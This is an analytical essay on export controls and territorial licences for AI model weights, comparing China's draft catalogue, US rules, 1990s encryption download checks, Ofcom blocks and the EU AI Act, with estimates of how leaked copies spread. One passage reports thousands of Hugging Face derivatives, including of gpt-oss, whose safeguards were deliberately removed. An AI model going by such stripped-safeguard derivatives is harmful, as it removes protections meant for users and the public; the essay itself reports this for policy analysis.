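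Most existing open models are exempt from these rules because the announcement excludes technology already in the public domain, for example through an open-source release or an academic paper. 荣 concludes that this exclusion covers the open versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. ERNIE 5.0 is not exempt, because Baidu has kept its weights closed.

### What China counts as an export

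The ministry explained its approach in a Q&A published by 新华网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The test, it said, is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad is therefore an export. Letting foreigners use the model through an API, an app or a website is not, and neither is installing a lightweight version on a user's own device.

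Future open-source releases come under the catalogue, but the ministry promises them an automatic licence or similar treatment, so a company can export almost as soon as it files. The ministry promises the same for some other cases it considers lower-risk, such as a Chinese company installing its model on its own cloud servers abroad. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports that past releases are outside the rules and that future ones get automatic licences.

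| What the developer of a frontier model does | United States | China's October 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the weights for anyone to download | Outside the EAR once published | An export, with an automatic licence |
| Sends the weights to one foreign company | An export; 4E091 required a licence on paper until November 2026 | An export that needs a licence, automatic in some lower-risk cases |
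| Lets foreigners use the hosted model | Not an export in BIS's older opinions, but treated as one in the June 2026 letter | Not an export |

China's approach fits the ordinary meaning of "export" better, since it depends on whether the technology leaves the country. The US approach in June depended on what a foreigner could do with the model. That approach better matches the department's fear of cyberattacks, because an attacker can use a model without possessing its weights, but the exclusion for published material does not match that fear at all.

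China's definition is wider in that a company must also register if a foreign entity comes to own or control its technology, even if no files are transferred. 荣 links this concern about foreign control to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. China's planning agency prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus said the deal was off.

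### Registration before the licence

The draft licences are not yet compulsory, but companies have had to register since 16 October. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad or licenses it for use there. It must name the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the value of the deal. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

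Registration did not immediately stop open releases. Within a week, 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* reported that two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered and then completed an open-source release and overseas licensing. The account belongs to China's state broadcaster and was answering claims that Beijing was blocking AI exports, so it had reason to pick encouraging examples. Still, the two cases suggest that early registration worked more like a notice than a request for permission. The announcement calls for information but describes no stage at which officials approve or refuse.

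### What a licence before release can and cannot do

A licence requirement applies while the developer still holds the only copies, but that helps only if somebody examines the model before officials grant the licence. If a company can export as soon as it has filed, officials have almost no time to test the model. They would usefully learn who was publishing what, but they could approve a dangerous model without knowing it. Any mistake would be as permanent as it is under the US rules.

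Beijing may not need a formal refusal to stop a Chinese company from releasing weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that it could already do so by legal or other means. He infers that officials did not consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. He thinks the government wants both open models and control, and has not decided how to balance them. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change its mind, since it already monitors the Chinese internet closely, but thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests might. If he is right, the government could turn the automatic licence into a real review without changing the list of models it covers.

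The ministry has not explained how the entries for cyberattack technology apply to a general-purpose model. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding security flaws. A leading model may be able to do both, though it was built for many other uses. If the ban applied to every model able to generate malicious code, the automatic licence for open-source releases would be of little use to developers of the most capable models. If it applied only to systems built for attacks, as the DMCA applies to tools designed to break digital locks, a more capable general-purpose model could still be released under an automatic licence.

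If the exemption for technology already in the public domain applied to a restricted model as soon as it was published, a company could benefit from releasing the model without applying for a licence. Judge Kaplan worried about the same incentive in the DeCSS case. The draft makes more sense if the exemption covers only lawful releases, or releases made before the catalogue takes effect. China could then punish the company, though it could not recall the copies.

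## What geo-restricted downloads and licences achieve in law

A publisher can try to keep a file out of a country by refusing downloads from there, by granting no licence to people there, or by doing both. Neither step removes copies that have already arrived. But either can change who is legally responsible, in four ways:

- it may give the publisher a defence, because it took the precautions the law asked for;
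- it may be evidence of where the publisher meant to distribute the file;
- it may support a contract or copyright claim against people who use the file anyway;
- it may shift legal duties to whoever brings the file in.

### The 1996 rule on posting encryption software

The clearest example of a defence comes from the Commerce Department's encryption rule of 30 December 1996, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce* (1996). A publisher could post controlled software online without exporting it if three conditions were met:

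1. The publisher's system checked the address of every computer that requested the file and verified that it was in the United States.
2. The system warned every recipient that export controls applied and that exporting the software required a licence.
3. Every recipient actively confirmed that they understood this.

A publisher that preferred another method could ask the bureau to approve it in writing.

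The publisher's legal position depended on its precautions, not on where the software ended up. If someone in Ohio clicked through the warning and then emailed the program to Berlin, that person was the exporter, and the publisher could cite its checks in its defence.

The rule also depended on where recipients were, not on their nationality. It defined an export of encryption software as sending the program out of the United States or giving it to a foreign embassy or affiliate inside the country. The deemed export rule did not apply, so a German student in Boston could download the software.

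### MIT's server and Netscape's two browsers

Publishers ran such checks before the Commerce Department wrote them into its rules, while the State Department still controlled encryption as a weapon. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave away PGP from a server that Jeffrey Schiller maintained in his spare time. *Why can't I get PGP from MIT* (Schiller, 1996) explains how the server screened users. They first had to answer questions about export law and licensing. The server then looked up the name of the user's computer and accepted it if it ended in .edu, .com, .mil, .gov, .us or .ca. All other computers, including those with names ending in .net or .org, had to be on a list of exceptions. Schiller was getting about 20 requests a day for additions to the list.

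Domain name endings did not reliably show where a user was. A foreign company with a .com name could pass the check, while a user in New Jersey whose provider had a .net name had to write in for access.

MIT asked about citizenship too. Its March 1996 form for PGPfone, a program for encrypted voice calls, limited downloads to US citizens in the United States and Canadian citizens in Canada (Schiller, 1996, *PGPfone Distribution Authorization Form for Canada*). The German student in Boston would have failed that test in March but could have passed the Commerce Department's test in December. MIT could not verify the answers, but someone who lied on the form could hardly claim later that they hadn't known the rules.

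Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the time, produced a US edition with strong encryption and an export edition with weaker encryption. In July 1996 it was offering the US edition for download with written permission from the State Department. Weinstein (1996), in *Netscape download requirements*, told a cryptography mailing list that the permission was temporary because the department had not finished a new policy. In return, Netscape had agreed to collect each user's name, address, email address and telephone number, and keep them in case investigators needed them. A notice on the form warned that false statements could violate the arms regulations. Anyone who objected could use the export edition or buy the US edition in a shop.

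Netscape's server also checked whether the answers were consistent. It rejected the form when Peter Junger, who later sued over his course website, entered a New York area code with a Cleveland address. Green (1996) quoted Junger's account in *address verification databases* and replied that the US edition was already on the usual foreign download sites. Such a check is more likely to catch a typing error than to stop a foreigner who looks up a real American address. Yet Netscape had done what the State Department required, so it had a defence even though its browser was available abroad.

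Other publishers could not count on the same treatment. In *Netscape download requirements*, Junger (1996) asked to see the permission's terms and quoted a Netscape employee who had described it as "pretty specialized". The December rule improved on this by listing measures that any publisher could adopt without asking first.

Netscape needed two editions for only a few more years. Netscape (1997) announced in June that it could export a browser with 128-bit encryption, much stronger than the export edition's, for use with certified websites and other approved applications. After the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, the company offered strong encryption to everyone in 23 languages, according to InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser*.

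### What remains of the download check

The January 2000 rule exempted publishers of encryption source code from screening downloads (Federal Register, 2000). In October, the government extended the exemption to free object-code programs built from public source code (Federal Register, 2000).

BIS's *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software* still applies the check to certain other encryption products, but the check now screens for foreign governments rather than foreigners in general. It covers computers outside the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and signs of a government user include an address ending in .gouv or .mil. Recipients must also confirm that the software is not for a government user. A German company can therefore download a product that a German ministry cannot. An official downloading from home would probably pass the address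 check, but would have to make a false declaration.

BIS has no equivalent rule for model weights, though it could write one. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* objects that export controls on open models would force developers to verify their customers, "destroying the core of open access". This objection overstates the burden of a check like the one in section 734.17, which is largely automatic and requires little more from the user than a click. The objection is fair for a rule based on nationality, such as the one in the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, because no address check could satisfy it.

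### Blocking the UK

Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models and pictures made with them, closed to UK visitors at the end of 24 July 2025. In a notice that a forum user copied into *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, the company blamed the Online Safety Act, which requires websites to protect UK users from illegal and harmful content, wherever the operator is based. It said a team of its size could not manage the age checks, legal risk assessments and personal liability for staff.

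The UK regulator Ofcom, which enforces the act, accepts that services can avoid the act's duties by blocking UK visitors. In October 2025, it closed its investigations of four file-sharing services because they had done so, though it reserved the right to reopen them (Ofcom, 2025). Linklaters' *The first proper year of the UK's Online Safety Act* describes such services as entirely outside the act. If Ofcom treats Civitai the same way, the company has no duties under the act as long as its block works.

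Ofcom's case against a US-based suicide forum helped clarify how well a block must work. The forum had blocked UK addresses, but registered users could still log in from the UK. Ofcom found the block ineffective and inconsistent, and fined the provider £950,000. The forum then closed the gap, and in July 2026 Ofcom (2026) announced that it had no further powers to use. People with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, could still get in, as could a very small number of registered users without one. But Ofcom could identify no further way for the provider to keep UK users out without affecting users elsewhere, and the act gives it no power over the site's worldwide use.

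A block does not cancel liability for past conduct. The forum still owes the fine, which it had not paid by July, and collecting it may depend on whether an American court will recognise a UK judgment. When the image site Imgur blocked British visitors in 2025 during an investigation, the UK's data protection regulator warned that leaving the UK would not remove responsibility for earlier breaches, according to ISPreview's *Popular Image Sharing Site Imgur.com Blocks Access to UK Visitors* (2025).

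The Online Safety Act regulates services, which their operators can stop providing in the UK, but a user needs only one visit to obtain a model. Someone in Leeds who downloaded an image model from Civitai before the site blocked UK users still has the file, and the block did not make it unlawful to keep or use.

### Meta's and Tencent's licences

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds licence rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. End users of products that contain the models are exempt. Meta included similar clauses with Llama 3.2 and 3.3. For Llama 4, it cited "regulatory uncertainties" about the EU's AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*.

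The clause does not bar the models from Europe. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, an American company may have its developers in Paris work with them and may sell products containing them in the EU. But the company's EU-based affiliates may not take part in developing or distributing those products, and a developer who lives in Paris may not use the models for a private project.

Tencent, a Chinese technology company, restricts its licences by place. Its licence for Hunyuan 3D 2.0, a model that generates three-dimensional objects, grants rights only in the "Territory", which Tencent (2025) defines as the whole world except the EU, the UK and South Korea. Licensees may pass the model on only within the Territory, and must include a copy of the licence. Any use outside the Territory is "unlicensed and unauthorized". The restriction also covers the model's output, so a designer who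 makes an object with it in Toronto may not display that object in Lyon. That is odd, because in the same licence Tencent claims no rights in what users generate. Tencent's September 2025 licence for Hunyuan Image 3.0, which generates pictures, excludes the same places.

The two approaches lead to different results for the same people:

| Who wants to use the model | Multimodal Llama 4 | Hunyuan 3D 2.0 |
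|---|---|---|
| A French company working in Paris | No rights | No rights |
| An American company's employee working in Paris | Allowed for the company's work | Not allowed there |
| A Canadian company selling a product with the model in France | Allowed | Not allowed |
| A French resident visiting New York, for a private project | No rights | Allowed while there |

A developer's claim against someone who ignores these terms depends on whether that person ever had a licence. If a Canadian company accepts Tencent's licence and then supplies the model to customers in France, it has broken a contract. Tencent can then end the licence, demand that the company delete the model, and sue in Hong Kong, whose courts have exclusive jurisdiction under the licence.

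Someone in Madrid who downloads Tencent's model is harder to sue for breach of contract, because the licence begins with a statement that it does not apply in the EU. Tencent would probably have to sue for copyright infringement instead. That claim could succeed for the program code in the release, but it is more doubtful for the weights, since copyright generally protects human authorship and nobody chose the individual numbers. Meta would face the same difficulty with a French company that never received any rights under its licence.

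Only the developer can enforce a licence's geographic restrictions, and it may not want to. Meta's stated concern was regulation, so it gains little by suing a student in Lille who experiments with Llama. A government therefore could not rely on these restrictions to keep a model out of its territory.

### What a block shows about the publisher's intent

Some laws make liability depend on where a publisher meant to distribute a file or on what it knew about the recipients. A regional block can help the publisher on both points. When Meta released Llama 3.2, Hugging Face blocked users in the EU from downloading the multimodal versions. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* reproduces the notice that the publisher "has disallowed access to this model in the EU". The smaller text-only models remained available. Hugging Face also offers publishers gated downloads, for which users must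 log in, share contact details and sometimes wait for approval.

A licence clause excluding a country is better evidence that a developer kept its model out of that country if the developer also blocks downloads there. A developer that lets anyone in Paris download a model with one click will find it hard to argue that it kept the model out of France, whatever the terms of its licence.

Meta's clause and Hugging Face's block do not exclude exactly the same people, because the licence depends on where someone is based and the block depends on where their connection appears to come from. A German tourist in New York can download a multimodal Llama model but has no right to use it. An American company's employee in Paris may use it for work but cannot download it from the blocked page. Defense Distributed's screening has the same problem.

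Collecting information about users can also count against a publisher. If Netscape's records had shown it sending the US edition to an address in Moscow, it could hardly have denied knowing. A publisher that posts a file for everyone usually knows much less about who receives it. Under the January 2000 encryption rule, posting source code for anyone to download did not establish "knowledge" of a prohibited export or oblige the publisher to investigate who was downloading it. Other export restrictions still applied, so a publisher could not knowingly send the code to a banned customer.

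Regulators also look at what a publisher tells the visitors it blocks. The suicide forum's landing page for UK visitors promoted ways around the block, and the forum removed that text after Ofcom intervened. Such advice suggests that the publisher never meant to keep those visitors out.

### When someone else brings the model into the EU

Under the AI Act, a provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. A provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available there, and a free download can count.

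A developer may want to avoid these duties by staying out of the EU, but it cannot control what its customers do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) cover the case where a developer supplies a model to a company outside the EU, which builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. According to Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025), the developer is normally still the provider. But if the developer has "clearly and unequivocally excluded" distribution and use of the model in the EU, the company that brought the model in should in principle be the provider instead.

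The exclusion must also cover building the model into AI systems meant for the EU, as BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains. Meta's clause probably doesn't meet this condition, because it lets a Californian company put Llama 4 in an app and sell the app in Germany. Meta would then remain the provider, even though Meta's licence would not let a German company build the same app.

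Tencent's clause comes much closer, since it forbids any use or distribution in the EU. It is less clear whether the clause matters for Hunyuan 3D, which may not be a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's rough test, a general-purpose model is one that took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Hunyuan Image 3.0 is more likely to meet that test.

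A harder case is a model that people in the EU can download directly even though its licence excludes them. Under the Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market. The developer could argue that its licence offered nothing to anyone there, but that argument would be stronger if the repository had also blocked EU downloads. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, though a model that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

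When the duties do shift, they may fall on a company that cannot perform them. A small Canadian firm that built Hunyuan Image 3.0 into a product for France would have to summarise training data it had never seen. The Commission lets companies that substantially modify a model document only their changes, but that concession would not cover this firm, which would be responsible for the whole model. The firm would also breach Tencent's licence. Most companies in that position would be wise to choose another model, so the exclusion could keep Hunyuan out of commercial products even if Tencent never sued anyone.

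Excluding the EU may also disqualify a developer from the AI Act's exemption for open-source models, which removes some of the paperwork unless the model poses systemic risks. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), the licence must let people freely obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and any check on users must not be discriminatory. A licence that refuses everyone in the EU seems to fail that test, as does Tencent's requirement that companies with more than a million monthly users ask for separate permission. If a court found that the exclusion had not kept a model off the EU market, the developer probably could not use the exemption.

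### Whether a territorial clause costs a release its "published" status

A territorial licence may also stop a model from counting as "published" under US export law. A file is published, and so outside the EAR, when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR). Tencent's licence lets recipients distribute its model "exclusively in the Territory". If an American developer used the same clause, a recipient in Canada could not lawfully pass the model to someone in France, which looks like a restriction on further dissemination. It is less clear whether Meta's clause counts as such a restriction, because it withholds rights from people and companies based in the EU but does not stop other licensees from selling products there.

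The developer could reasonably reply that ordinary copyright restrictions are not enough to make a work unpublished, because section 734.7 lists libraries as a way of publishing, and nearly every library book is under copyright and may not be freely copied. Book publishers have also long divided their rights by territory, and a paperback marked as not for sale in the United States is still published. BIS likewise accepts that encryption source code can count as public even if its author charges a royalty on products built from it.

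But section 734.7 also describes public dissemination as "unlimited distribution". The Wassenaar and EU definitions state that copyright alone does not take a file out of the public domain, but section 734.7 does not. Even if BIS reads that principle into it, a clause forbidding anyone to send the file to 29 named countries restricts distribution more than a copyright notice does.

The method of exclusion should also matter. A licence clause on an open download page leaves the file available to everyone in practice, so treating the model as unpublished would protect very little. The case for treating it as published is weaker if the developer blocks downloads by region. It is weaker still if downloads are gated and the developer decides whom to approve, because the file is then available to selected applicants, not to the public.

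No BIS guidance or court ruling appears to address whether a territorial licence clause defeats published status, perhaps partly because the answer has rarely mattered. A publisher that successfully refuses all foreigners makes no exports and does not need the exemption for published material. A developer that excludes only some countries does need it, but losing it would not usually mean needing a licence, because the Commerce Department has repealed ECCN 4E091, the only entry on its control list that named model weights. But the model would remain subject to the EAR after its release, so BIS could still send the developer a letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

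An American developer could reduce that risk by refusing EU downloads on its own site while allowing everyone else to redistribute the model anywhere. This would strengthen its claim that the model was published under US law. But the permission to redistribute would undermine its claim to have clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU, so it would probably remain the provider under the AI Act if someone else brought the model into the EU.

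## How far copies spread and what restrictions slow down

A territorial clause or a download check can settle who is legally responsible for a copy, but its practical value depends on how many other copies exist and how easily people can find and use them. Many of the numbers come from people with a stake in the answer, and they measure different things: copies of a file, web pages that mention it, or other products that do the same job.

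### Encryption made abroad

Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted substitutes for American encryption, not copies of it. They found 805 products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. They searched the web, trade magazines and buyers' guides, and asked for information on newsgroups and mailing lists. Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group that opposed the export controls, paid for part of the work.

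At least 167 of the 805 products used ciphers stronger than DES, the ageing US standard. The team thought foreign products were on average about as good as American ones, though quality varied widely in both groups.

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* and found 865 products. Of these, 546 were foreign, and 44 per cent of the foreign products were free. About 600 of the entries came from readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter, and the rest came from app stores, Wikipedia lists and similar sources. Schneier and his colleagues call the total a lower bound and were still adding entries at the last minute.

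Schneier and colleagues say the 1999 survey showed that export restrictions "did nothing to reduce" the worldwide availability of encryption. A count of foreign products cannot show that, because nobody knows how many people would have used strong encryption without the controls. The controls may have increased the number of foreign products by keeping American competitors out of foreign markets.

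The 2016 survey has better evidence on whether code persists. TrueCrypt, a free disk-encryption program, survived after its anonymous developers abandoned it in 2014. Two years later, teams in France, Germany and Tanzania were maintaining their own versions, and a GitHub search found 182 projects containing copies of the code, though the researchers did not know how many of those were working products.

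### What the encryption controls slowed

The 1999 report also contains evidence that the controls had an effect. It quotes a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which found that American software still dominated world markets. The study also suggested that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of their general-purpose software. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser, so a weak export edition affected far more users than one would guess from the number of foreign alternatives.

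The export rules mainly limited key length. Before late 1996, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, the Munitions List covered products with keys longer than 40 bits. The new rules let companies export 56-bit products if they submitted plans for products with key recovery, which gives someone other than the user a way to unlock the data. A thousand computers that each tried a million keys a second would try all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys in 18 minutes, but would need more than two years to try every 56-bit key.

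Some foreign customers paid to get round the limit. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. It had half of the European internet banking market by 1998, according to an advisory committee's report quoted by Hoffman and colleagues. Baltimore Technologies, which had offices in Dublin and London, sold a product that sent traffic from 40-bit browsers through its own 128-bit program. A bank could afford such a product, but a small shop or an ordinary user was more likely to stay with the default, so the controls worked best against people who were not trying to evade them.

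The export rules also created a security flaw. To comply, engineers built a deliberately weak mode into the protocol that protects web connections. Companies could export strong encryption after 2000, but many servers still accepted the weak mode fifteen years later.

*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche et al., 2015) described an attack that became known as FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a server could ask the server for a 512-bit export key, and faulty browsers would accept it even though they had asked for a strong one. The attacker could then break the key within hours on rented computers and read the traffic.

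Adrian and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, reported a related attack, Logjam, on a different method of agreeing keys. After a week of preparation, an attacker could break individual connections that used the 512-bit version in about a minute. Because 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers shared the same underlying number, that one week's work let an attacker target connections to 7 per cent of the encrypted websites among the million most popular. The victims could be Americans, even though the export rules were never meant to deny Americans strong encryption.

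### DeCSS and its mirrors

Counts of DeCSS copies varied with the counting method. Kaplan recorded that by July 2000 Corley's website linked to nearly 500 sites that claimed to offer the program. Readers had sent in the addresses of their own sites, and Corley's staff at first checked that each site had the file.

Web searches found fewer sites. According to Proskauer Rose's *Plaintiffs’ Post-Trial Brief Concerning Remedy and Defendants’ First Amendment Defense*, written for the film studios, a defence expert looked at 100 to 200 sites from his own search and estimated that only 20 to 30 per cent of them, or 20 to 60 sites, offered DeCSS. Most of the others only discussed the program or the lawsuit. The studios' expert reported finding five to ten sites with the source code and one with the object code. The brief is one party's account, but the estimate of 20 to 30 per cent is fairly credible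 because it came from the other side's witness.

Legal pressure removed copies of DeCSS. The studios' head of anti-piracy testified that about 60 per cent of the sites posting or linking to it had stopped by mid-May 2000, after the preliminary injunction and a round of warning letters. According to the brief, postings had also risen sharply in December 1999, when a California judge refused a temporary order against them. But a user needs only one site to get the program, so removing sites does not reduce access proportionally.

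Nearly four weeks after Kaplan's ruling, *2600* had replaced its links with a plain-text list of more than 200 addresses, according to LinuxSecurity's *A Bug in the Legal Code*. Readers could still get the program by pasting an address into a browser. The list was less than half as long as in July. The ruling may have discouraged some people, though some sites may have closed for other reasons.

Protesters also published DeCSS in forms that few people would use to copy a film. A slide in USENIX's *Other DeCSS Issues* lists T-shirts printed with the source code and an online gallery that included a version in haiku. The legal news service Out-Law reported that a mathematician had found a prime number of more than 1,000 digits that represented the code. These versions added little to the supply of DeCSS copies, but they showed how hard it is to define what a court has banned.

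Such protests depend on the code being tiny. A 1,000-digit number holds about 400 bytes. A 2-terabyte AI model written out as a number would have about 4.8 trillion digits.

### The Liberator files

The best-known figure for the Liberator is 100,000 downloads in two days. Memmott (2013), in *After 100,000+ Downloads, Group With 3-D Gun Plans Goes Dark*, reported it on the day the files came down. According to Reason's *Blueprint for 3D-Printed Gun Draws at Least 100,000 Downloads in Two Days*, the figure came from a member of Defense Distributed, which had an interest in a high number. The company could see its own server's records, but a download count does not measure how many different people took the file.

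The count also leaves out copies that people got elsewhere, which is why International Business Times called 100,000 "probably a low estimate". Users uploaded the files to The Pirate Bay several times and downloaded them thousands more times, according to HuffPost's *3D-Printed Guns Are Now On Pirate Bay For Download*. In Smithsonian magazine's *3-D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet*, an unnamed insider said The Pirate Bay had never removed a file because of outside pressure.

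Other hosts cooperated. Mega, the file-storage service that Defense Distributed had used for its downloads, removed the public links. But Silicon UK's *Kim Dotcom Declares 3D-Printed Guns Scary, Removes Links From Mega* pointed out that users might have copied the files into private accounts that Mega's staff could not read, so nobody could count any such copies.

When Judge Lasnik blocked the files' release in July 2018, the publicity created new demand. By six o'clock the next morning, the protest site CodeIsFreeSpeech.com had reported more than 100,000 hits and nearly 1.5 terabytes of downloads, according to a Washington Times article reposted by the Firearms Policy Coalition. That is about 15 megabytes per hit, so many visitors probably downloaded files, though one person can produce several hits. The coalition's president guessed that hundreds of thousands of people had the files, but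 gave no count.

These numbers measure access to a file, not the number of guns. In 2013, Memmott put the printer's cost at $8,000, which few curious downloaders would have spent. Hobby printers now cost a few hundred dollars, and people who had no printer then can still get the files.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta's first LLaMA model is the closest precedent for a restricted release of weights. On 24 February 2023, Meta offered it to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. A week later, users of the message board 4chan posted a link to the whole package on BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, people soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta responded with takedown requests.

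In a letter summarised in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023), two US senators blamed the leak on Meta's vetting, which they wrote seemed to have been minimal. Stricter vetting might have delayed the leak, but the number of applicants made it hard to prevent. Meta later reported more than 100,000 requests for access to the model, but not how many it had approved or how many people had the weights when they leaked.

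The more people a developer lets download a model, the more likely it is to leak. Suppose *N* people download it and each re-uploads it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that nobody re-uploads it is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| People with the weights (*N*) | Chance of a leak if *p* = 0.001 | Chance of a leak if *p* = 0.0001 |
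|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 700 | 50.4% | 6.8% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39.3% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

With 5,000 recipients, a leak is almost certain even if 999 out of every 1,000 can be trusted. The chance of a leak stays below 1 per cent only if each recipient's risk of leaking is below about two in a million. The table also shows why a hosted model is easier to keep in one place: its developer can limit the weights to a few dozen employees.

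The values of *p* are guesses, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that recipients act independently. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a model attracts no interest and nobody leaks it, and a 10 per cent chance that people take up its release as a cause and each recipient leaks it with probability 0.01. The average risk per person is still 0.001, but the chance that at least one of 5,000 recipients leaks the model falls from 99.3 per cent to about 10 per cent, because nobody leaks it unless its release becomes a cause.

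Real recipients influence one another. DeCSS and the gun files spread faster after courts intervened, because protesters encouraged each other to copy them. A well-publicised prosecution could discourage copying, as could a hidden mark in each copy that identified the person who leaked it. If recipients act independently, a mixture of reliable and careless people is slightly more likely to leak than a uniform group with the same average risk.

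### Why a download block fails differently from a website block

A website block has to work each time someone visits. A block that stops 99 out of 100 attempts to use a discussion forum from Britain prevents most British use that day and can do so again the next day. When somebody finds a gap, whoever runs the block can close it, and the people who used it lose access.

If the same block protects a file and people make 5,000 attempts to download it, about 50 succeed. Once one of those people re-uploads the file, others can get it without passing the block, so fixing the block no longer helps. A single failure can therefore defeat a download block, while a website block can be useful even if it fails regularly.

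Blocking a whole hosting site has the same weakness. When Hugging Face became unreachable from mainland China, a mirror site had to copy each model into the country only once to supply every developer who knew about the mirror.

A leaked copy is still worse than an official one because users have to find it and trust that nobody has tampered with it, and they may miss later corrections. A company that worries about the licence may avoid it. A block can therefore keep many cautious users from a model long after determined users have it.

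### Derivatives and lost licence terms

People modify openly released models as well as copying them. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025. Five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, so people were adopting new releases quickly. The total includes original models and does not show how many are re-uploads, so it is not a count of copies.

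Some modifications remove the restrictions that a developer trained into a model. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reported thousands of versions on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Hundreds of them were modified from gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025 after delaying it for more safety tests. If OpenAI withdrew the original, those versions would stay on Hugging Face until the site or each uploader removed them, and private copies would still exist after that.

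When people modify models, the licences also tend to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards more permissive ones, often in breach of the original licence. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found this pattern in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, which linked each modified model to the one it came from across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt and colleagues (2025) traced models into finished software by comparing licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5 per cent of the steps from a model to an application, the software's developers dropped restrictive clauses by applying a permissive licence.

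Neither study examined territorial clauses separately, but those clauses are part of the same licence files. A developer in Lyon could therefore find a modified version of a Tencent model with a label that permits any use anywhere. The label would not grant rights Tencent had withheld, but the developer might have no reason to suspect a problem. A territorial clause is least likely to influence people several steps away from the original release.

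### File size and hardware

The size of modern models gives a state some advantages that it lacked in the 1990s. A model with 2 trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 2 terabytes, more than all the gun-file traffic reported for the protest site in 2018. Few people will host such a file for free, and a hosting company can easily notice it.

Size does not prevent copying, however. A two-terabyte model takes about 4.4 hours to transfer at 1 gigabit per second, and just under two days at 100 megabits per second, a more ordinary home speed. In 2000 the studios' expert needed about six hours to swap two compressed films online, as Kaplan recorded, and Kaplan still considered online copying a growing threat. BitTorrent spreads the cost of hosting among the downloaders, and the model also fits on a portable drive that someone can carry across a border.

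Running the model is harder than copying it. PGP and DeCSS ran on ordinary personal computers. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 2 terabytes of weights would fill 25 chips, before counting the memory needed to process a request. Storing each parameter in half a byte reduces the number to 13, usually with some loss of quality. Most individuals cannot buy that equipment, but they can rent it, and a company or criminal group with money can buy or rent it. The hardware requirement therefore excludes casual users more reliably than well-funded ones.

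Smaller models weaken the limit that hardware places on who can run a copy. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one's answers, a method called distillation. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 model, which has 671 billion parameters, along with six distilled versions that have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion. At half a byte per parameter, the 32-billion-parameter version takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a good home graphics card. Distilled models are usually less capable than the original, so hardware still matters for the most demanding tasks.

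The original LLaMA release shows the same range, with four versions of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the smallest took up 14 gigabytes and the full set 236. A leak of all four gave both hobbyists and laboratories a version they could use.

### The months until a comparable model appears

Even a restriction that nobody evades loses its value once people can get something just as good elsewhere. In the 1990s, foreign companies could write new programs from published encryption methods, at little cost beyond skilled labour. Matching a leading AI model takes a great deal of computing power as well as skilled labour, but by recent estimates the delay is still only months.

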